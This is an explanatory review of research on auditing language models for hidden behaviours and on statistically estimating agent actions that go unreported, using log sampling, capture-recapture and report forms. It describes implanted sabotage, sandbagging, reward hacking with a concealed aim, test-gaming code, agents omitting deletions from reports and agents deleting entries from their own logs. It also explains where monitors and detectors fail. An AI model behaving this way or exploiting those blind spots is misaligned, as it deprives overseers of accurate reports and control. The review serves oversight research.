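The investigator did slightly worse with the summaries than with conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the standard scenarios, which are fairly narrow and mostly give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage. Keeping only the most alarming transcripts may have added to the problem, since mild behaviour would rarely score high enough to be kept.

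The effect of Petri's summaries varied by behaviour. Some of the models defer to users who are wrong, which is easier to see over a long conversation. The investigator identified this in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 without them. Other models care strongly about animals and withhold information from users who might harm animals. For this behaviour, the summaries reduced the number of successful runs from 60 to 37, although the investigator could still have asked about animals itself. The researchers had implanted each behaviour in four models, but an auditor who relied on Petri alone could easily conclude that the first was common among these models and the second fairly rare.

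Running more conversations of the same kind may not help auditors much. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes 1,500 Petri audits each of GPT-4.1 and four versions that researchers had trained further. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning, the original averaged 2.82 and the other versions between 2.91 and 3.04. Multiple-choice questions revealed differences in behaviour much more directly. The paper suggests that a short conversation rarely puts a model under enough sustained pressure to reveal a disposition, but does not test this explanation.

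### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence about a model without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this.

The investigator didn't try text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill an answer, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

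Misleading evidence also distracted the auditor from questions that would have worked. After reading Petri's summaries, the auditor questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering a model towards honesty had a similar effect, because it often made the model admit to faults it didn't have.

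Even accurate evidence didn't help if the investigator couldn't work out what it meant. One group of models gets steadily more excitable as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Another group cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. A tool that reads a model's internal activity picked up signs of competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Checking that evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place.

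### Introspection adapters

Instead of searching for a hidden behaviour, an auditor could train the model to describe it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model to change how it responds. The method works as follows:

1. Start with one model, in most of the experiments Llama 3.3 70B.
2. Make hundreds of copies and implant a different known behaviour in each. One copy might introduce errors when someone asks it to correct spelling, and another might always recommend the cheapest house.
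3. Write a description of each behaviour in the first person, as the answer to general questions such as whether the model does anything unusual.
4. Train a single adapter on all the copies together, so that each copy gives its own description when the adapter is attached. The implanted behaviours stay fixed, and only the adapter changes.
5. Collect the adapter's reports on copies held back from step 4, score them for accuracy, and train it to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.
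6. Attach the finished adapter to a new model made from the same original, and ask it the same kind of question.

Step 4 makes the method more than memorisation. Every copy gets the same questions and the same adapter, so the adapter can produce the right answers only by using something that differs between the copies. Shenoy and colleagues think the copies already contain this information and need only a little help to report it, because even a far smaller adapter worked fairly well. They don't claim that the models are introspecting in the strict sense that Binder and colleagues tested.

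On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with generated prompts, which would leave the adapter barely ahead. The adapter's reports included at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, so much of what the investigator missed was probably in the reports, mixed with incorrect descriptions.

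A harder test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model had 52 habits, all serving the aim of getting higher scores, and its training had also taught it not to disclose this aim. Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 2 of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that nobody had trained into the model directly. None of the answers disclosed the aim of getting higher scores.

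An auditor could correct all 16 habits without removing the aim behind them, which could then produce new ones. The adapter had learned from models that each had one main behaviour to report, so it may not have learned to describe what several behaviours have in common.

### An adapter for a single model

An introspection adapter is easy to reuse once it has been made, but making it takes a lot of resources, and the auditor can't tell in advance whether it will work on a particular model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), a method that instead trains a new adapter for each model, using only that model and the data that changed its behaviour.

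They first run the model on up to 500 examples from this data and the same number of ordinary prompts, recording its internal activity just before it would answer. They then subtract the average for the ordinary prompts from the average for the training examples. The difference should represent what the model learned to do.

They then train the adapter on 37 general prompts about the model's behaviour, none of which mentions the behaviour they are looking for. The training penalises the adapter if the model's activity while answering moves too far from the pattern they found. A further penalty keeps the model describing the behaviour in English, because a model that had learned to reply in French might otherwise just reply in French.

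Kutsyk and Zieliński tested both kinds of adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven each had a different hidden behaviour, and the eighth, a control, had only learned to answer more thoroughly. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of its five answers described the right behaviour. SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66 and the introspection adapter's averaged 0.39.

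The introspection adapter's hit rate varied widely, from 1.00 for a model that inserted French phrases into its answers to 0.00 for one that sometimes answered entirely in French. SAR's hit rate was above 0.10 for every model. The introspection adapter did better on three of the seven behaviours, so neither method is always better.

Counting the best of five answers gives higher rates than an auditor would get in practice. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 67%, but the auditor would still have to work out which answers were right.

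SAR also needs the training data, and an auditor who has that could read it instead. Reading it works well if the data shows the behaviour openly, but a model can learn something broader than its examples. One model had learned to give false answers to trivia questions and then also gave them to other kinds of direct questions. With SAR, it described itself as generally saying things that weren't true. An automatic judge counted 420 of its 500 answers as general descriptions of this kind, while the introspection adapter produced none. Independent raters agreed with the judge on only about 30% of such cases across the models they checked, so the true number for SAR is probably much lower.

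A further experiment suggests that SAR does more than repeat the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an adapter for each of five training stages of the model that answers in French. They used the same data each time, but the hit rate was 0.08 or less before the model had properly learned the behaviour and above 0.50 afterwards.

### Invented reports

Both methods often produce confident descriptions of behaviour that the model doesn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński classified 59% of all the introspection adapter's answers as inventions, and about half that share, 29%, of SAR's. But by their independent raters' labels, the adapter produced only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many inventions as SAR, so SAR's real advantage may be smaller.

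The introspection adapter's answers were most often invented when it had nothing correct to report. For two of the models, including the one that answered in French, at least 99% of its answers were invented. An auditor would have been better off with no answer, because the invented ones would have sent them looking for something that wasn't there.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their adapter, which tends to attribute behaviours from its own training to models that lack them, especially when they attach it to the original Llama model. Blandfort and Pawar think models repeat a general picture of an AI assistant when asked about themselves. The adapter's errors are similar, except that the picture comes from the adapter's training.

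A report can also identify a behaviour correctly but get a detail wrong. Several of the behaviours appear only under a certain condition, and reports from both methods often included an invented one. For example, a model might correctly report that it switches to French but add that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish. An auditor who tested Spanish greetings would see nothing unusual and might dismiss the whole report, including the part that was true.

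Invented reports, like false admissions, make true ones weaker evidence. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two models that deliberately do badly on certain tests, a behaviour that ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. With the adapter, the models claimed some behaviour of this sort in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that don't do it. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a model was underperforming on purpose, one such claim would raise that to about 19%, which is enough to justify further testing but not a conclusion.

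Researchers want to tell whether a model's reports about itself are reliable without already knowing the right answers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses the same internal information both to describe its preferences and to make its choices. This test would not require anyone to understand what the reports say. It could be very useful if it works on models that researchers have not trained for the purpose, because an auditor of an ordinary model has no list of true behaviours to check the reports against.

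### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these success rates depend on how researchers implanted the behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because brief training on one behaviour leaves clear traces that ordinary training might not.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by implanting the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in different ways. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each habit about equally often. They then used a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity, and counted how often it led an investigator to identify the habit. The average was 41.1% over all the models they had trained directly, and 10.8% for models where they had worked the habit into the developer's own training data, which is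 closer to how a habit might arise naturally. The models were very small, and the gap varied with the habit and the tool.

Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models that each followed a hidden rule when making a decision. The training had made the models worse at conversation and their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original models'. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one tool for reading internal activity improved most on those that recovered the most general ability. They found a related pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. There is therefore no simple way to convert a success rate on implanted behaviours into one for natural behaviours.

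The results on unplanned behaviour are weaker. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that people had adapted and published for their own purposes. They measured whether each had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 areas such as fraud and privacy, and trained adapters to report the change. The table gives the share of correct answers from their best adapter on models it had not seen in training, compared with always giving the answer that was most common in training:

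| | Adapter | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models, familiar areas | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma models, familiar areas | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen models, new areas | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma models, new areas | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The adapter learned something, but for the Gemma models in new areas it was hardly more accurate than the constant answer. This matters because an auditor is most likely to need help with a kind of harm that nobody has measured yet. Yoshida and colleagues also found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity did about as well as the adapters in some tests, though the classifier can't describe a change in words.

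Natural behaviours may also be present from the start, with no earlier version of the model to compare. Shenoy and colleagues simulated this by training an adapter on a model that already had an implanted behaviour, without teaching the adapter to report it. The model described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter.

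The most encouraging evidence on natural behaviour comes from a method that doesn't ask the model anything. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, although the researchers had chosen the models that showed their behaviour most clearly.

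They also tried it on a version of Qwen that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found this behaviour, but had not found the model raging at users or recommending hard drugs. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the model's score for false claims about code was 64% of its score when all of them could change. For each of the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%.

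This comparison has a weakness. Ordinary safety training probably discourages rage and advice to take drugs more strongly than false claims about code, so those two behaviours might be harder to train into the model for that reason alone. A similar test on Gemma, which tends to express distress in long conversations, avoids this problem by comparing distress with answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds. Gemma learned to express distress with fewer weights than it needed for either of the other behaviours.

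Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. An auditor can use the method without knowing when the behaviour appears, but someone must already have thought of the behaviour and written examples of it.

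## How can evaluators estimate and reduce what is missing?

An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour still doesn't know how often it happens, or how many other behaviours nobody has thought to look for. Evaluators can estimate both from a fairly small number of logs if they choose the logs well. They can also get more information from the agents by asking better questions and requiring fuller reports. All these methods can fail without any sign in the results, so evaluators need to know what each one assumes.

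### Reading a random sample of the silent sessions

Suppose an agent works through 10,000 sessions, and 200 of its closing reports mention deleting a file that the user wanted to keep. Evaluators read the logs of those 200 sessions and confirm 180 deletions. They then pick 490 of the other 9,800 sessions at random, read those logs, and find 10 unreported deletions.

| | Sessions | Logs read | Deletions found | Estimated deletions |
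|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report mentions a deletion | 200 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Report doesn't mention one | 9,800 | 490 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 690 | 190 | 380 |

The evaluators read one silent log in 20, so each deletion they found there counts as 20. That makes about 200 hidden deletions and 380 in all, more than twice the 180 they could confirm from the reports. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling, because the evaluators sort every session using evidence that is quick to check, then examine a sample using evidence that takes longer to check. It also lets them measure the reporting probability instead of guessing it. Here it is 180/380, or about 47%.

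Because the estimate is based on only ten deletions, the 95% confidence interval for the hidden deletions is wide. It runs from about 100 to 360, which puts the total between 280 and 540. Even at the low end, the agent left out about a third of its deletions.

If the evaluators had found no deletions in the 490 logs, the other logs could still have contained some. Each hidden deletion had a 5% chance of entering the sample, so the chance of missing 60 of them would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. The evaluators could then have been fairly confident that the agent had hidden fewer than about 60 deletions, and so had made fewer than about 240 in all.

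These figures assume that readers notice every deletion in the logs they read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) allows for missed flaws when calculating how many transcripts someone must read to rule out a flaw that affects 5% of them. If a person notices the flaw 80% of the time, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing it, and the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is about 5%. An AI scanner that detects half the flaws needs about 120 transcripts for the same confidence. If readers notice 80% of deletions, the estimate of 200 hidden deletions rises to 250, and the upper limit of 60 rises to about 75.

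A plain random sample is also a slow way to study something rare. If a group makes up 2% of records, collecting 500 cases could mean screening about 25,000 records (*ProxyGuard*, 2026). Evaluators can save work by reading more logs where they expect to find cases, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes such a sample of police crash reports, which a model had searched for mentions of pregnancy. The sample drew heavily on reports where the model's rating was uncertain, and included 100 where it rated a pregnancy nearly certain and only 25 where it rated one unlikely.

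In the deletion example, suppose a program flags 800 of the silent logs because they contain a delete command, and these include 160 of the 200 hidden deletions. The other 40 happened inside scripts. If the evaluators read 245 flagged logs and 245 unflagged ones, their margin of error would shrink by about a third for the same amount of reading. Each deletion they found in an unflagged log would represent about 37 in the estimate, so a single one would change the result a lot. But if they skipped the unflagged logs, they would miss all 40 deletions made by scripts.

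The method fails when the logs don't record the behaviour, since no weighting can correct for that.

### Comparing two detectors

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how much their detectors have missed by comparing the results of two of them. Suppose two programs check the same sessions for unwanted deletions. One searches the tool calls, and the other compares the user's files before and after each session. The first finds 60 deletions and the second finds 50, with 20 in common, so together they have found 90.

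The second program found 20 of the first one's 60 deletions, or a third. If it also found a third of all the deletions, its 50 imply a total of about 150. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch, so the method is known as capture and recapture. Chapman's formula, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) sets out, adjusts it for small numbers:

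total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases that each detector found, and *m* is the number that both found. The estimated total is 61 × 51 / 21 − 1, or about 147 deletions, which leaves about 57 that neither program found. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 109 to 186.

The calculation requires that a case found by one detector is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Two detectors that read the same reports violate this requirement badly. Suppose there were 150 deletions and the reports mentioned 60 of them. One detector finds 50 of the 60 and the other finds 48, with 40 in common. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 60, with an interval of about 57 to 63. This is a good estimate of how many deletions the reports mentioned, but it leaves out the 90 they didn't mention. Two language models reading the same closing message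 would have this problem even if different companies had made them.

The estimate will instead be too high if one detector mostly finds deletions by command and the other mostly finds deletions by script, because they will have few cases in common. If they find 60 and 50 cases with only 5 in common, the formula gives about 518. False alarms also raise the estimate. Suppose one list contains all 100 real cases, while the other has 50 entries, of which only 40 are real. The simpler version of the formula gives 100 × 50 / 40, or 125.

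In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used the method to check logs, which evaluators usually treat as the truth. But logs can lose entries when software crashes, and Theodoro cites research in which agents, sometimes unprompted, deleted entries from their own traces when this raised their reward.

Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the programs that collected two of the logs, so that real entries went missing. A separate program counted every action to provide a check on the estimates. In a typical run of about 330 actions, roughly 22 were missing from both logs and from the final state of the files and outgoing messages. The final state didn't show actions that the agent later undid.

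Comparing the logs with the final state gave 95% intervals that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly from around times when the laptop had gone to sleep or was running on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls to 90%. Comparing the two logs only with each other gave intervals that contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were about 54 actions too low on average. The same shutdowns had affected both logs, so their agreement revealed little about what both had lost.

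Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss. When both logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left nothing in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an evaluator would have had no warning. In another test, the agent ran 86% of its actions through scripts that neither log listed action by action, and the interval's success rate also fell, to 76%.

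Theodoro concludes that an evaluator has to check these conditions by examining how the system records its work. If every action passes through one program, that program can number the actions. Gaps in the numbers reveal most of the lost entries, but entries lost at the end of a session leave no gap.

### Estimating how many kinds nobody has seen

The two previous methods count cases of a behaviour that someone has already defined. Evaluators may also want to know how many kinds of behaviour they have not yet seen. Suppose they read a random sample of logs, find 150 actions that an agent should have reported but didn't, and sort them into 30 kinds. Twelve of the kinds occurred once and six occurred twice.

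The kinds they saw only once are the useful ones. If a search keeps finding things it has found many times before, it has probably found most of what is there, but many single finds suggest that others are still missing. The statistician Anne Chao turned this into a formula, in which *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice:

expected number of kinds ≥ kinds seen + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

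Here that is 30 + 144/12, or 42, so the evaluators should expect at least 12 kinds that they have not seen.

The formula is exact on average in a large sample if all kinds are equally common and occur independently. Suppose there are *S* kinds, and each turns up *λ* times in the sample on average. The expected number that never turn up is *S*e^(−*λ*), the number that turn up once is *λ* times this, and the number that turn up twice is *λ*²/2 times this. Dividing the square of the second number by twice the third gives the first. If some kinds are rarer than others, more kinds will be missing than the formula gives, so Chao's figure is a lower bound.

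The estimate is also imprecise, with the usual 95% interval in this example running from about 33 to 75. It also depends heavily on how the evaluators sort their cases. If they decided that two of the kinds seen twice were four kinds seen once each, the estimate would rise from 42 to 64. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao's formula to composers missing from collections of historical music, also treats the choice of what counts as a "species" as a crucial step.

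Researchers have applied such methods to language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers could have, because counting the meanings in a few answers gives too low a number. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) concerns how many theorems models know. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that its estimates cover only what its own sampling method could reach but has not yet. The same limit applies to an evaluator who samples only coding sessions in English.

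A related method, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. The estimate is roughly *f*₁ divided by the number of cases, or 12/150 = 8% in the example. If one session in 25 contains an unreported action of this sort, about 0.32% of sessions would contain one of a new kind, or about 3,200 in a million.

This figure varies by chance, so evaluators who check it after every session and stop once it is low enough will tend to stop when it happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that remains valid however often evaluators check. On the SWE-chat coding sessions, this limit was tighter than the one from the Good–Turing method with a simple correction for repeated checking.

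Their method lets developers choose what counts as a new kind of failure. One practical rule is to count a failure as new if none of the fixes so far would have prevented it. The basic version of the method works only if the test sessions are a random sample of the system's eventual use, but an extension handles other samples when their difference from real use is known.

Neither method works on the results of red-teaming, because red-teamers search deliberately for a system's weaknesses rather than sampling at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low. A team's findings can depend on its members, instructions and tools.

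### Asking the same specific questions every time

Medical researchers have compared volunteered and prompted reports since at least the 1960s, because they often have to rely on patients to tell them about a drug's side effects. Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies, most of which compared an open question such as "How have you been feeling?" with a checklist of symptoms. Three of the studies randomly assigned people to one or the other and recorded how many reported at least one problem:

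| Study | Question | People who reported a problem | Problems per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent, 2006: men with enlarged prostates | Open, two versions | 14% and 13% | 16 and 20 |
| | Checklist | 77% | 322 |
| Ciccolunghi, 1975: people outside a drug trial | Open, two versions | 41% and 36% | 61 and 52 |
| | Checklist | 89% | 503 |
| Spilker, 1987: people outside a drug trial | Open | 80% | 173 |
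| | Checklist | 93% | 350 |

(The review gives a range of 0.12 to 0.64 and calls these figures risk ratios, but they match the differences between percentages in its own tables. The checklists therefore raised the share of people reporting a problem by about 12 to 64 percentage points.)

Many of the extra reports were probably trivial or had nothing to do with a drug. The people in Ciccolunghi's study weren't testing a drug, but they ticked about five problems each. In six of the ten studies that asked the same people both kinds of question and compared the problems they reported, the open question tended to bring out the more severe or troublesome ones.

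But the checklists also found problems that mattered. In Greenhill's 2004 study of 59 children, an open question produced 48 reports, and doctors acted on 31% of them. A detailed review of each part of the body then added 129 reports. Doctors acted on only 15% of these, but the review produced about half of all clinically relevant reports. In Sheftell's 2004 study, 7.5% of migraine patients rated a problem as severe on the checklist that they had not mentioned when asked an open question.

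Based on this research, evaluators should ask the open question first, because a list gives people ideas about what to report. They should then ask the same specific questions in the same words after every session, and check a random sample of both the "yes" and the "no" answers against the logs. Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health* also suggests that researchers use both open and specific questions. For an agent, the specific questions should be about the session it has just finished, not about how it or AI agents in general tend to behave.

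In the example with 380 deletions in 10,000 sessions, suppose the agent admits to 90% of the deletions when asked, and also wrongly says "yes" after 2% of the other sessions. Evaluators would get 342 true admissions and about 192 false ones. By reading those 534 logs, they could confirm 342 deletions, compared with the 180 they could confirm from the reports. They would still need to sample the denials to find out about the other 38.

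*How experiences become data*, a study of two drug-interaction trials, concludes that no checklist could cover everything that participants forget or consider unimportant. A checklist may even discourage people from reporting problems that aren't on it. In Huskisson's 1974 study of arthritis drugs, patients reported unlisted problems more often when they had answered an open question. An "anything else" item may help a little, but it is also an open question, so it still relies on what people volunteer.

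People also withhold information when they fill in a checklist. In Monteiro's 1987 study, 36% of the patients who told an interviewer that their drug had caused sexual problems had not reported this on an earlier questionnaire, and some were secretly taking less of the drug. An agent may not feel embarrassed, but if its training rewards answers that report no problems, it could learn to deny everything on a fixed list. Evaluators should also question the agent while it still has the session's text, since it can't answer reliably without it.

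### Requiring agents to report what they didn't do

A developer can require every report to answer a set of questions, instead of asking them afterwards. The report form might ask for tasks the agent didn't attempt, attempts that failed, checks it didn't run, and changes it made outside the task. For each category, the agent would have to name the file or command involved, or write "none".

Because the form makes the agent write "none" instead of leaving the item out, a program can check the answer against the log. If the agent writes "none" under "checks not run" and the log contains no test command, the report is false.

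*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a case where such a form might have helped. A user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Each instruction for creating a table began with a comment, so the new code had discarded them all. If the agent had been required to state whether it had restarted the server, it would have had to restart it, admit that it hadn't, or make a claim that the log could disprove.

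Suppose an agent skips the tests in 100 sessions and fills in the form each time. It names the skipped tests in 70 sessions, writes "none" in 20, and gives an answer too vague to use in 10. A program can find the 20 false answers by searching the logs for test commands, so a person only needs to review the vague ones. Without the form, the agent might have mentioned the skipped tests in 30 sessions, and the other 70 reports would have looked normal.

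The form should ask for details, because bare mentions didn't help the readers that Xu and colleagues tested. Evaluators should also use it at every stage of a long job. In the study's sessions, readers of the reports were missing about 9 facts on average after the first of the user's four instructions and 22 after the last. About 19 of those 22 came from earlier stages, so the agents seldom later supplied what they had left out.

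The method fails if the agent learns to write the same thing every time. A sentence such as "I have not tested every edge case" is nearly always true and gives the reader no information about the session. An agent could also bury a deletion in a long list of harmless omissions. Developers can test for both problems by giving the agent some jobs that go well and others with a known fault, then checking whether the two sets of forms differ.

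### A practical order of work

The methods depend on one another, so it helps to do them in roughly this order:

1. Define the behaviour and the set of sessions. Someone has to decide, for example, whether deleting a temporary file counts. The set should include sessions that users abandoned.
2. Check the logs. Number every tool call as it happens, and compare a few logs with the final state of the files. Draw the random sample before the developer's normal deletion date.
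3. Read about 50 random logs before building a detector. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also recommends looking at sessions of different lengths, sessions with errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. These are good places to find new kinds of behaviour, but they will distort a rate unless the evaluators correct for how they chose them.
4. Write the specific questions and build a scanner from what turned up. Test both on sessions with planted cases, as well as on sessions where nothing happened.
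5. Estimate the rate with a two-stage sample. Add capture and recapture only if there are two quite different kinds of evidence, such as tool calls and the final state of the files.
6. Estimate how many kinds are still missing, and use Li and colleagues' limit to decide when to stop.
7. Change the report form, then take a new random sample. The agent's reporting probability will probably have changed, so the old one no longer applies.

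An evaluator who can make only one of these estimates should choose the random sample of silent logs. It doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or on two detectors being independent, and its margin of error is easy to calculate.

### Labour and privacy

At 15 minutes per log, one person would need more than four working weeks to read the 690 logs in the first example. Halving the margin of error would require reading about four times as many silent logs, or 1,960. Evaluators would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen logs to have a 95% chance of finding even one case of a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000.

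An agent's work on a single task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, which is more than anyone could read. Scanners can reduce the labour of reading, but people still have to check them. Mohl and colleagues' five reviewers graded about 1,500 transcripts to build and test scanners for four types of flaw. The scanners found some problems that were difficult or impossible for the reviewers to spot unaided, but they missed others, and their accuracy varied between tests.

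Detailed questions take time. In Greenhill's study, 74% of the doctors thought the full review of symptoms took too long. When the questions go to an agent, each answer uses computing time and gives someone more to read. Evaluators can weigh this against the time lost when reports go unchecked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found that when users challenged an inaccurate claim, sorting out the problem took, on average, 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

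Privacy risks are harder to quantify. Agents' logs can contain passwords, private code and other people's messages, which are difficult to remove reliably. In *Counting the Uncounted*, about a third of the police reports still contained a name, address or other identifier after two attempts to remove such details. Random sampling reduces exposure because people read hundreds of logs instead of thousands. Evaluators can also read the logs on the developer's own system and keep only the counts.

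Some customers will reasonably refuse to have their logs kept. Evaluators should then publish the share of sessions they couldn't examine and calculate how much those sessions could change the estimate. If the agent in the first example had also run 1,000 unlogged sessions, the estimated share of sessions with a deletion could be from 3.5%, if none of the 1,000 contained one, to 12.5%, if they all did.
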